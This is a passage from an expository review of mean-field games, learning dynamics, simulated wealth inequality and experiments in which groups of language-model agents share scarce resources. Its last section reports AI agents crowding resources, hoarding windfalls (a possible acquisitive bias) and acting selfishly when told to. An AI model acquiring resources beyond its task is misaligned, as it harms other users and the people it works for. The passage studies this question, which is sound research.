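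Treating different agents as identical adds a further error. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) bounds this error using the root mean square of the differences in agents' rewards and the largest difference for any agent in how states change. If 1 per cent of agents receive up to 0.1 more per period than the others, the root mean square is at most about 0.01. If a single agent's holdings grow by different rules, the bound includes that difference in full. The bound covers only what agents could gain by deviating, so holdings can become unequal even when the error is small, as in Becker's economy, where a tiny difference in patience determines who owns all the capital.

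Even a very small error can hide a slight bias. In the shared-resource game with k = 1, unbiased agents each take 0.5. Suppose they all acquire a bias of 0.02 but keep taking 0.5. An agent that acted on its bias would gain only 0.02²/2 = 0.0002, less than 0.2 per cent of its payoff. An error of exactly 1/√N would be smaller than this gain only with more than 25 million agents. Agents learning from noisy rewards would probably also be slow to act on such a bias, because they lose so little by ignoring it.

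Agents may also fail to reach an equilibrium because it is hard to compute. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding a mean-field equilibrium is in general PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with several players. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for such problems. For long-run equilibria, even finding a stable population for a fixed strategy is this hard. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain on why this matters: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." But not every economy is this hard to solve, and Light's method is fast when agents respond to a single number.

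### A simple game that never settles

Chotibut and colleagues show that learning agents can fail to reach the equilibrium even when a game has only one and it is easy to find. In their game, many agents choose between two resources, and the cost of using each resource rises in proportion to its number of users. The agents learn by multiplicative weights, which is online mirror descent for a game with a single decision. Each agent assigns a weight to each resource and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to the weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that resource's cost, where ε is the learning rate.

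If all agents start with the same weights, the share x that uses the first resource changes from one round to the next according to

$$x_{\text{next}}=\frac{x}{x+(1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

The equilibrium is b, the share at which both resources cost the same. The number a measures how strongly the population reacts to a difference in cost. With N agents and two cost coefficients that add up to 1, a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

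Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from b by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the distance shrinks only if ab(1 − b) is below 2. When b = 0.5, a must be below 8. The table shows the share of agents using the first resource for values of a on either side of this limit, starting from 60 per cent.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
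| a = 6 | 45% | 52% | 49% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 10 | 36% | 70% | 24% | 81% | 16% | 85% | alternates between 14% and 86% |

With a = 10, too many agents leave the crowded resource at once, which makes the other even more crowded. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for b = 0.5, every starting share strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the equilibrium if a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-round cycle. As a grows, nearly all the agents use one resource in one round and the other in the next.

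If b is not exactly 0.5, a large enough a makes the population chaotic. It then has cycles of every length and a large set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. For b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds about 9.5. As a increases further, the population alternates between two values, then among four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues extend the results to games with more than two resources and to agents that differ.

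Because agents in this game dislike crowding, continuous learning is guaranteed to converge. The failure to converge comes from the size of the learning steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) reports a similar effect in three models of learning. The models are identical when steps are infinitely small, but they can behave very differently with steps of ordinary size, even in symmetric games between two players with two actions each.

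In a large population, even small individual steps can be too big. With a learning rate of 1 per cent, *a* reaches 8 at about 800 agents, and with a rate of 0.1 per cent, at about 8,000. Agents can reduce their learning rate over time, but Chotibut and colleagues show that this fails if the population keeps growing fast enough. For example, if the rate after n rounds is proportional to 1/√n, a population that grows in proportion to √n can stay chaotic forever.

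This result may be weaker in practice because it depends on two assumptions. First, a grows with the population only because the resources stay the same size. If their capacity grew in proportion to the number of agents, costs would depend only on the shares, and a would not change. Second, all agents adjust at the same moment. If a random tenth of them adjusted in each round, the population would react about a tenth as strongly, and the limit for b = 0.5 would rise from 8 to about 80. A developer would remove this protection by updating thousands of copies of a model together.

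Some evidence suggests that small populations can also have trouble reaching equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Anuja Meetoo Appavoo and others in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related algorithm failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

### What a slight bias does in this game

Suppose agents can keep part of the first resource after using it, and acquisitive agents value this at 2 per cent of the resource's normal cost to them. If b was 0.5, this bonus raises it to 0.505. The limit for a rises from 8 to 8.0008, so the bias has almost no effect on whether the population settles.

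The bias remains small even if the population never settles. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the share's average over time always converges to b, even when the dynamics are chaotic. Each round changes the logarithm of x/(1 − x) by −a(x − b). The share stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so this logarithm stays within fixed limits. Its changes must therefore average to zero in the long run, so x must average b. With the bias, agents use the first resource 50.5 per cent of the time on average instead of 50 per cent.

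The swings themselves are much more harmful than the bias. The average cost to the agents, relative to the lowest possible, is

$$1+\frac{\text{average of }(x-b)^2}{b(1-b)}$$

where b is the share without any bias. A population that rests at 0.505 instead of 0.5 pays 0.01 per cent more than necessary. One that alternates between 14 and 86 per cent pays about 50 per cent more, and as a grows, the cost approaches twice the minimum. Agents that react too strongly can therefore waste far more than agents that want slightly too much.

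In a perfectly symmetric game, the population at worst alternates regularly, but any bias, even b = 0.505, leads to chaos if a is large enough.

Learning can also lead agents to use different amounts of a resource. *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, by Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, studies agents with different learning rates and starting habits. If a is below 8 for every type of agent, the population settles at a total share of b. But infinitely many equilibria have that total, and the agents' starting habits help determine which one they reach.

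In one example, b is 0.3. Half of the agents start by using the first resource 20 per cent of the time, and the other half start at 60 per cent and learn three times as fast. At the resting point, the two types use it 17 and 43 per cent of the time, respectively. The second type therefore uses the resource 2.6 times as much as the first, although neither values it more. Neither type profits from this, since both resources cost the same at equilibrium. Someone who saw only the usage figures might wrongly conclude that the second type was greedier. When agents learn faster and the population becomes unstable, total use still averages 30 per cent, but each type's average generally differs from its value at the resting point.

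In these games, learning can make the use of a resource swing between extremes. Agents cannot accumulate anything in any of them, so the games do not show whether learning concentrates wealth.

### Noise can steady learning and hide a bias

Learning agents usually explore, meaning they sometimes try options that look worse. A common method is softmax, which gives better options a higher probability but never rules out the others. Without it, as Laurière and colleagues point out, a tiny change in an agent's estimates can completely change its choice. Softmax makes the change gradual, so learning is more stable. The drawback is that agents may settle on an approximation of the equilibrium in which they still sometimes choose worse options.

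Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, work this out for the game with two resources. They add a number σ between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly agents forget past costs, which has the same effect as rewarding them for exploring. The share then follows

$$x_{\text{next}}=\frac{x^{1-\sigma}}{x^{1-\sigma}+(1-x)^{1-\sigma}\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

With σ = 0, this is the original game. With σ = 1, agents remember only the last round and respond to it by softmax.

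Forgetting can replace chaos with regular alternation. With b = 0.4 and σ = 0, the population eventually becomes chaotic as a grows. With σ = 0.25, this happens only at a much larger a, and with σ = 0.5, it never happens. However, forgetting does not help the population settle. For b = 0.5, the highest a at which it settles falls from 8 to 8 − 4σ. Lowering a does help, because agents then react less to cost differences and choose more randomly.

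Both kinds of noise pull the resting point away from b and towards an even split. The resting share x̄ satisfies

$$a(\bar x-b)=\sigma\ln\frac{1-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

When b is close to 0.5, a small change in b moves the resting point by only a/(a + 4σ) times as much. The table shows this effect for the bias that moves b from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

| Forgetting (σ) | Limit for a | Increase in use just below that limit | Increase in use when a = 2 |
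|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| 0.25 | 7 | 0.44 points | 0.33 points |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.38 points | 0.25 points |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 points | 0.17 points |

If agents remember only the last round, they settle only when there is enough noise to hide at least half of the bias. More of the bias would show if the agents later explored less.

Noise can also be mistaken for a bias. With b = 0.3, a = 4 and σ = 0.2, unbiased agents settle at about 33.4 per cent instead of 30. That increase is nearly seven times the half a percentage point that the bias adds without noise.

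Light bounds the payoff an agent can lose to noise in a much wider class of models. If softmax noise has strength λ and the agent has A possible actions, it loses at most λ ln A per period on average, with later periods discounted. For λ = 0.01 and ten actions, the bound is 0.023, more than a hundred times the 0.0002 that an agent gains by acting on a bias of 0.02 in the shared-resource game. To detect such a bias, an experimenter would need to compare the agents with an unbiased population that has the same noise, learning rates and starting habits.

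## Simulated populations of trained agents

Researchers have also trained agents in economies where they can save, trade or hold territory, and measured how resources end up distributed. The early simulations were small. *The AI Economist* (2021) trained groups of 4 and 10 agents to gather materials, trade and build. Inequality came mainly from differences in building skill and starting location, which the designers had chosen. Comparing simulations with mean-field theory requires larger populations, which some recent simulations have.

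### Households that learn to save

In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) put 20 households into the Krusell–Smith economy and let them learn how much to save. (RBC stands for real business cycle, a standard type of model of booms and recessions.) Each period, a household receives a wage if it has a job, earns a return on its capital and loses 2.5 per cent of that capital to wear. It then consumes a fraction of what it has and keeps the rest as capital.

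The reward is the logarithm of consumption, so capital is useful only for consuming more later. The designers fix this reward, the production technology and the risk of unemployment. The households learn only what fraction to consume. They observe their own capital and job status, the population's average capital and the state of the economy, but not one another's holdings.

| Households | Gini coefficient for capital |
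|---|---|
| Identical, before training | 0.08 |
| Identical, after training | 0.18 |
| Krusell and Smith's original model | 0.25 |
| Three with returns 20% lower, three with returns 20% higher | 0.33 |
| Three with no return on capital, three with returns 20% higher | 0.61 |

Before training, the households consume so much that none of them holds more than about 1.2 units of capital, so they are almost equally poor. They learn to save during training, and their holdings then diverge because some have better luck finding work. The rise from 0.08 to 0.18 therefore comes from households learning to save rather than becoming greedier.

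The identical households also match the mean-field model on two other tests. A linear function of average capital in one period predicts average capital in the next almost perfectly, and poor households consume a larger fraction of their wealth than rich ones. Gabriele and colleagues note that nobody has proved that independent learners must converge to a mean-field equilibrium in games like this.

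The Gini coefficients are less certain than they appear in the table. The 0.18 for identical households comes from a single run, and the coefficient ranged from 0.17 to 0.4 over eight such runs. The 0.33 for households with unequal returns lies within that range, so chance could explain much of the increase.

A 20 per cent difference in returns is also fairly large, and earning nothing on capital is extreme. The three households with no return learn to consume almost everything they have. If the other seventeen were as unequal as the whole population with milder differences, adding three households with nothing would give a coefficient of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.33, or 0.43. The rest of the increase to 0.61 must come from greater inequality among the seventeen, even though their returns are the same in both cases.

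Only one experiment has slight differences between households. Its nine households cover every combination of capital and labour productivity, each set at 0.98, 1 or 1.02. The more productive households end up richer, at "overlapping yet distinct" levels of wealth, but Gabriele and colleagues do not report a Gini coefficient.

Theory predicts a much larger gap in the long run. These households face no individual bad luck, and Becker's argument about patience also applies to returns, so the three with the most productive capital should eventually own all the capital. But with a discount factor of 0.95, a 2 per cent difference in productivity takes about 480 periods to halve one household's total wealth, including the value of its future wages, relative to another's. An episode lasts 500 periods, which may be too short for the full effect to appear.

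### One network or many

All the households in this simulation share one neural network. Its inputs include each household's productivity when productivities differ, so households with very different returns can learn to behave differently. But productivities of 1 and 1.02 are nearly the same input, so the network will probably respond to them in nearly the same way. Training does little to correct this, because small errors in saving barely affect the training objective.

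Identical households cannot develop different habits under this arrangement. In *An Economy of Neural Networks* (2021), agents instead learn from their own differing experiences. The table compares two versions of these learners with fully rational agents and with American survey data.

| | Gini coefficient for wealth | Share of top 1% | Share of top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agents | 0.41 | 3.9% | 15.2% |
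| Learners, more rational version | 0.49 | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Learners, less rational version | 0.54 | 5.8% | 20.1% |
| Survey data | 0.77 | 30.9% | 53.7% |

Wealth is more unequal among the learners because they differ in how they make decisions as well as in luck. Some learn to hold no wealth and then never get the experience that would teach them to save. An agent that learned to save too much might get stuck in a similar way, leaving it with a bias toward acquiring wealth that nobody designed into it. Even so, learning raises the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth by only about two percentage points.

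### From 20 households to 100,000

Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, rebuilt Gabriele and colleagues' economy to run on graphics processors. They trained 200 identical households and then 100,000, again with one shared network. With 200 households, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.20 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100,000, the relation between average capital in one period and the next was even closer to a straight line, as expected if mean-field theory describes the population well.

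Some of the measured inequality may be left over from the starting conditions. Each household begins with a random amount of capital between 10 and 70 units, which already implies a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and the simulation lasts only 200 periods.

Montagnani and colleagues then gave 200 households unequal returns on capital by drawing each household's productivity from a log-normal distribution. Over 110 training runs, they raised the distribution's spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm, from 0 to 0.5. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.20 to 0.72 at a spread of 0.4 and then levelled off. At a spread of 0.5, the poorest 80 per cent of households held less than a fifth of all capital, down from 70 per cent when returns were equal.

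These differences are again large. At a spread of 0.4, the most productive of 200 households would typically earn about 2.8 times the average return. At 0.05, the smallest spread above zero, it would earn about 15 per cent more than average. Montagnani and colleagues state no coefficient for that setting, which is the closest to a slight difference. Like Carroll and colleagues, they were looking for a spread that matches real inequality, so the match at 0.4 to 0.5 does not show what causes that inequality.

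The behaviour of the richest households is also the hardest to learn, because few households ever become that rich. When Yang and colleagues trained their simulated households on few trajectories, equally rich households in different runs could make quite different choices. More training data reduced these differences. Any estimate of concentration depends heavily on the richest households, so it should come from several long training runs.

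Training can also affect the total amount of capital. Gabriele et al. and Montagnani et al. report the same production function, depreciation rate and discount factor of 0.95, but average capital settles at about 25 units in the first simulation and about 13 in the second. Without unemployment risk, rational households would hold about 11 units at a discount factor of 0.95 and about 39 at 0.99.

The discount factor is a likely explanation. Gabriele and colleagues report average consumption of about 2.7 and discounted rewards that add up to almost 100. Those figures fit a discount factor of 0.99, because 0.95 would give a sum of only about 20. If training used 0.99, the households were more patient than the listed parameters imply, and a routine training setting had a large effect on how much they accumulated.

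None of these simulations varies how much households want capital for its own sake. A simple test would add a small bonus to each household's reward for every unit of capital it holds. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no individual risk, a bonus of 0.001 per unit per period would raise average capital by only 4 to 5 per cent if all households stayed alike.

They might not stay alike, however. Michau and colleagues found that a shared taste for wealth can divide a population when the interest rate is above the growth rate, as it is in this economy, where growth is zero. Montagnani and colleagues' 110 runs took about two hours in total, so computing time would not prevent trying this.

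### Copying another household's saving rate

Agents can also learn by imitation. Asano, Kolb and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model*, simulated 100 households that do not optimize. From time to time, each household copies the saving rate of whichever other household is consuming the most, with an error of up to one percentage point. The researchers fixed this rule, and the saving rates result from it.

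The result depends on how often households update. According to an approximate formula derived by Asano and colleagues, households that update on average every 10 periods end up saving about 18 per cent of their income, while those that update every 50 periods save about 42 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that maximizes long-run consumption. Frequent updates favour low saving because a household that cuts its saving can consume more immediately, and its consumption falls only later.

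If the average time between updates is longer than about 250 periods, the population splits into rich households, which save about 90 per cent of their income, and poor ones, which save about 5 per cent. The average saving rate still stays close to 50 per cent.

Such different habits can coexist because, when overall saving is at its best level, capital earns 5 per cent per period and wears out at the same rate. A household that always saved 90 per cent would then end up with about 170 times as much capital as one that always saved 5 per cent, but both would consume the same amount. Agents that compare only consumption therefore have no reason to prefer either habit.

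A small change in returns upsets this balance. When capital is scarce, returns are high and poor households start to copy the high savers. As capital builds up, returns fall, until a rich household copies a low saving rate and its consumption rises above everyone else's. Others then copy it and run down their capital too. Households therefore move between the two groups, and the richest do not stay rich permanently. At any given moment, however, the population is extremely unequal, even though no household values capital for its own sake.

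Nagel, Heitzig and Schöll (2023), in *Capital Inequality Induced Business Cycles*, derived equations for a modified version with many more households and applied them to a population of 250,000. In this version, households are more likely to copy those that consume more, but do not always copy the top consumer, and they sometimes choose a saving rate at random. Most again save little, while a small group saves a lot and owns most of the capital.

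When 250 households, about 0.1 per cent of the population, switch from the highest saving rate to a moderate one, they can tip the whole economy. They keep their capital and consume much more than before, which leads other households to copy the moderate rate. In the limit of infinitely many households, random switches average out and these shocks disappear. Mean-field theory therefore omits an effect that is important even with 250,000 agents, because a few of them hold so much capital.

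Imitation can also spread wasteful competition. Li, Ge and Shi (2026), in *Involution Game with Migration and Spatial Heterogeneity of Social Resources*, simulated 2,000 agents on a grid that compete for fixed local resources with either low or high effort. High effort requires twice the investment and wins a larger share, but creates nothing new. Agents tend to copy others with higher payoffs, and high effort becomes more common when there are more resources to compete for. A mean-field analysis gives the same general pattern. The study measures how many agents choose high effort but not how unequal their holdings become, so it can't show whether competition concentrates resources.

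### How some agents become owners

In another kind of simulation, agents learn where to look for resources. In *Competing for Resources*, De Mulatier, Pinneri and colleagues studied agents that never fight and choose among sites with different payoffs. Only one agent can use a site at a time, and an agent that finds a site occupied incurs a penalty for looking for another.

When the sites are not overcrowded, agents trained by reinforcement learning settle on different sets of sites but receive the same average payoff, and their average strategy matches the mean-field solution. With overcrowding, some agents become lasting owners of sites with medium payoffs and receive more than the rest. They become owners through luck in their early learning, not through a stronger preference for payoff. Ownership may arise at medium sites because many agents keep trying the best sites but learn to avoid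 a medium one that is almost always occupied.

An agent that returned to its site slightly more persistently than others might have a better chance of becoming an owner. De Mulatier and colleagues did not test this because all their agents have the same goal.

Agents can also learn to keep others out by force. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), twelve agents gather a regrowing resource and can temporarily remove one another from the map. Where an area is easy to close off, the first agent to learn to exclude the others can keep most of the reward for a long time, until others learn to get in.

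### Learning a game while trading wealth

*A Game Theoretic Model of Wealth Distribution* (Pinasco, Rodriguez Cartabia and Saintier, 2017) simulates 10,000 agents that learn a game while playing it for money. The agents start with equal wealth and meet in random pairs. The loser of each game pays the winner a fraction ε of its wealth, and both players then become slightly more likely to choose the action that won. The agents learn which actions to choose, while the stakes and the speed of learning stay as the researchers set them.

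In one game, the first of two actions always beats the second. Every agent eventually learns to choose the first, after which all games are draws and wealth stops changing hands. Agents that were more likely to choose the winning action at the start end up richer. The faster the agents learn, the more equal the final distribution of wealth is, because agents have less time to profit from an initial advantage.

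The other game is rock-paper-scissors, which has no best action. The population's average strategy approaches an equal mix of the three, but each game can still have a winner and a loser, so wealth keeps moving between agents. For an infinite population with an average wealth of 1, Pinasco and colleagues calculate that the variance of wealth approaches ε/(1 − ε), and their simulations come within 2 per cent of this. The Gini coefficients in the table assume that wealth follows a gamma distribution, which closely resembles the simulated results.

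| Fraction of wealth the loser pays (ε) | Predicted variance | Simulated variance | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.36 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 9.10 | 0.87 |

Inequality grows with the stakes, but a single agent ends up with all the wealth only at ε = 1, where the loser hands over everything. The yard-sale model has a single winner because its stakes depend on the poorer agent's wealth. Here the stakes depend on the loser's wealth, so a rich agent usually risks more than it can win. At ε = 0.1, an agent with twice the average wealth can expect to lose half of its excess within about 20 games.

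## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In most of the models so far, the modeller sets the agents' goals through a payoff function. With agents built on language models, an experimenter describes a situation in words and the model replies with a choice. The model's tendencies come from its training on text as well as from its instructions, so such an agent could be slightly acquisitive without anyone intending it. No experiment described here varies that bias in small steps, but several show how groups of these agents share a limited resource, and a few measure which agents end up with it.

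### Seven models and one scarce resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either requests the resource or holds back. If there are more requests than places, the system overloads.

Each language model only predicts the next request count from a list of recent ones. Code outside the model uses this prediction and the resource's capacity to compute a probability q that there will be room. The agent then requests the resource with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's prediction, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

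Johnson switched on three features in turn: a mix of different models, learning, and groups. With learning, an agent's p changes by small random amounts. Agents form groups with others whose p is similar, and leave when their loyalty falls too low. Johnson programmed the rules for learning and groups, so whether the language models would form groups unprompted remains an open question.

The effect of these features depends on the capacity-to-population ratio. Below a ratio of about one half, the simplest population, whose agents ignore one another and request a place with a probability equal to the ratio, overloads least. Above one half, diverse populations that learn overload least. Groups reduce overload when places are scarce but increase it when places are plentiful. With 15 agents, they lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points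 at 0.67.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of this. The table compares seven agents that match their requests to the capacity with seven agents that toss a fair coin regardless of capacity.

| Capacity | Overload rate if agents match the capacity | Overload rate if agents request half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
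| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, as in Johnson's experiment, and the 94 per cent is close to the 91.5 per cent that Johnson measured at capacity 1 with all three features on. Johnson also reports that requests in this population stay at around three or four even when more places are available. So the pattern may arise mostly because demand hardly responds to capacity. If so, the overload rate at high capacity is low because the agents leave places empty, not because they coordinate well.

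At capacity 1, agents that follow their model's prediction win 84.2 per cent of their rounds, while the system overloads 91.5 per cent of the time. Their win rate is high mainly because the scoring rule also counts holding back as a win whenever the system overloads. They can obtain the resource in at most 8.5 per cent of rounds, so they must win at least three-quarters of all rounds by holding back.

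In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used larger commercial models in groups of three or four and told them the capacity. With four agents and two places, the larger models overloaded the system 72.5 per cent of the time and the smaller ones 53.8 per cent. Agents tossing fair coins would overload it 31 per cent of the time. The runs also differed in the agents' instructions and in how much randomness they used, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

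The instructions are closer to a shared bias. With three agents and one place, the overload rate was 25 per cent when all three had a short instruction to be cautious and 89 per cent when the instruction was to be optimistic. But Mori and Johnson did not test three agents with neutral instructions, so it is unclear how much of the 89 per cent was due to the optimistic instruction.

The agents that made requests most often were not the most successful. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents into three types by their behaviour. One type made requests in 85 per cent of rounds, and its figures imply that it succeeded in about 11 per cent. Another made requests in 59 per cent and succeeded in about 38 per cent. The most cautious type succeeded in only about 2 per cent, and three of its agents got nothing in 100 rounds. These agents come from runs with different capacities, so some of the gap may reflect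 easier conditions rather than better choices.

### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents can also waste a resource by crowding into one part of it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it on either of two servers. Server A fails and later recovers with room for six jobs per round, while server B always has room for two. The agents see a status report that is two rounds old, so it still lists A as down after A recovers.

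Many agents never tried server A after it recovered. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 61 per cent of its deadlines. After Ezaki and colleagues added a 69-word explanation that A might recover, the model missed 7 per cent.

Agents that knew A had recovered still divided their requests poorly. In a further test, nine agents had one round left and all saw a record showing that A worked again. The two servers could finish eight jobs between them. Four of the five models tested sent almost every request to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9.

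This is not an equilibrium. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth succeeds two times out of three by joining them but would be certain to succeed at B. In equilibrium, each agent would choose A with probability 0.81, and the group would finish 7.3 jobs on average. The agents did not know how many others were left, but giving two of the models this number did not end the crowding.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without instructions on how to use it. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

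| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns use the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups. Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often in both, but their choices spread out within each group when the numbers differed. The loss therefore comes from copies that respond alike to the same input.

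No agent benefited from more than one completed job, yet most groups wasted a quarter of the capacity. The same behaviour, sending everything to A, did no harm when only six jobs were left or when there was a second round.

### Larger groups take too much

Agents may also take too much because they forget to divide the sustainable harvest by the size of the group, a mistake that an observer could easily take for greed. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tests groups of 5 to 100 agents that harvest from a shared pool of 100 units. Under four standard prompting methods, more than 20 per cent of agents take too much when there are 100 of them. With two of these methods, an agent calculates what a single harvester could sustainably take, which is half the pool, although the sustainable share for 100 agents is only about half a unit each. A method that divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents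 almost eliminates the problem.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. They told three language models to write strategies that were either selfish or good for the group, and then to turn these strategies into code. They then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. The table shows the long-run results, with welfare measured on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

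| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The payoffs in the public-good game show why group size matters. An agent that contributes gives up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides among all members, so the agent gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. As in a mean-field game, an agent in a large group has almost no effect on its own surroundings. Small groups also differ more from one another by chance, so some can consist entirely of cooperative agents and do well enough for others to copy them.

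The selfish agents were explicitly told to be selfish, rather than having only a slight tendency, and Willis and colleagues chose the rule for copying. The results suggest that a small acquisitive minority could grow if users imitate whatever earns the most, but they don't show how quickly this would happen in practice.

### Biases that no single agent has

A group can also develop a bias that its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found this in groups of language-model agents that had to agree on a word. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the experiment to different group sizes. Randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they do not, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. With no history, the model Qwen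 QwQ-32B chose the two words equally often. But its populations settled on one word more often than the other, because the model reacts differently to the two words' histories.

Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, of which there are 1,365. This let them simulate very large populations cheaply and write down a mean-field equation:

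$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_{i,j}x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

Here x_k is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j.

Small populations can settle on either word, depending on early chance events, but large ones that reach agreement always settle on the same word. For one pair of words, populations of GPT-4o agents chose the favoured word in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown, and this share rose to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With another pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other.

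Conformity has a similar effect on opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents and finds that the majority's influence stays the same or gets stronger in larger groups, while the bias towards one opinion tends to weaken. Agents in both experiments gain from agreeing or tend to conform, so they reinforce one another, which allows a shared bias to grow. Neither experiment involves resources, so it is unknown whether a preference for acquiring them could arise in the same way.

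In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested whether a population responds smoothly to incentives. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions. One position gave a reward, and another at the far end gave a bonus for doing what the experimenter wanted. Agents also earned a little extra for standing together. Every agent went to the bonus position when the bonus was clearly larger, and nearly all gathered at or near the reward position when the reward was clearly larger. In one borderline case, with a bonus of 6 and a reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one near the bonus.

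Qian concludes that smooth mean-field models do not describe any of the language-model populations tested so far. This conclusion is too broad if it includes mean-field games. In a mean-field game with these payoffs, agents would also gather where the payoff is highest, and the benefit of standing together can create several equilibria. The experiment is evidence against a model in which agents stay spread out. Its results resemble the earlier tipping example, in which a slight bias has little effect unless the population is already close to a threshold.

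### Who ends up with the resources

A few experiments do measure how resources end up distributed. In another part of Qian's study, three agents bet against one another for 40 rounds. One had perfect information, and the other two had signals that were wrong 10 and 25 per cent of the time. The best-informed agent held at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth at the end of all five runs.

In theory, if agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference in their information. An agent with perfect information would then double its wealth about every two rounds relative to an agent whose signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If two agents' signals were wrong 10 and 11 per cent of the time, the better-informed agent's relative wealth would still double every 32 rounds. A tiny advantage in information would therefore work much like a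 tiny difference in patience. In Qian's test of the rule, however, the error was up to 0.046 per round, more than twice the difference in growth rates between the agents with 10 and 11 per cent error, so the test cannot confirm the rule for such small advantages.

Qian also gave identical information to two agents with the same model and goal, and chance alone left them with unequal wealth in two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so one bad bet could ruin an agent permanently.

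The largest such economy, described in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), is modelled on a tourist district in Nepal. Its 100 agents work and shop, and some own businesses. In the longest run, which lasted 26 simulated weeks, the Gini coefficient for wealth fell from 0.674 to 0.643. The agents started with unequal wealth, so most of the inequality at the end was there from the beginning.

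Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, which still had 97 per cent of it about 13 days later. People typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. The agents may have an acquisitive bias, or they may just be inert, since they also rarely changed a price. Their holding on to money mostly kept rich and poor agents where they were, because unspent money did not reach other agents, but it did not make wealth more concentrated.

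Money did build up in the town's businesses. Between the lowest and highest levels of tourism, their revenue rose 4.6-fold while wages stayed flat, so the share of revenue paid as wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent. The owners could have raised wages but did not, though nobody had to be greedy for the money to build up.

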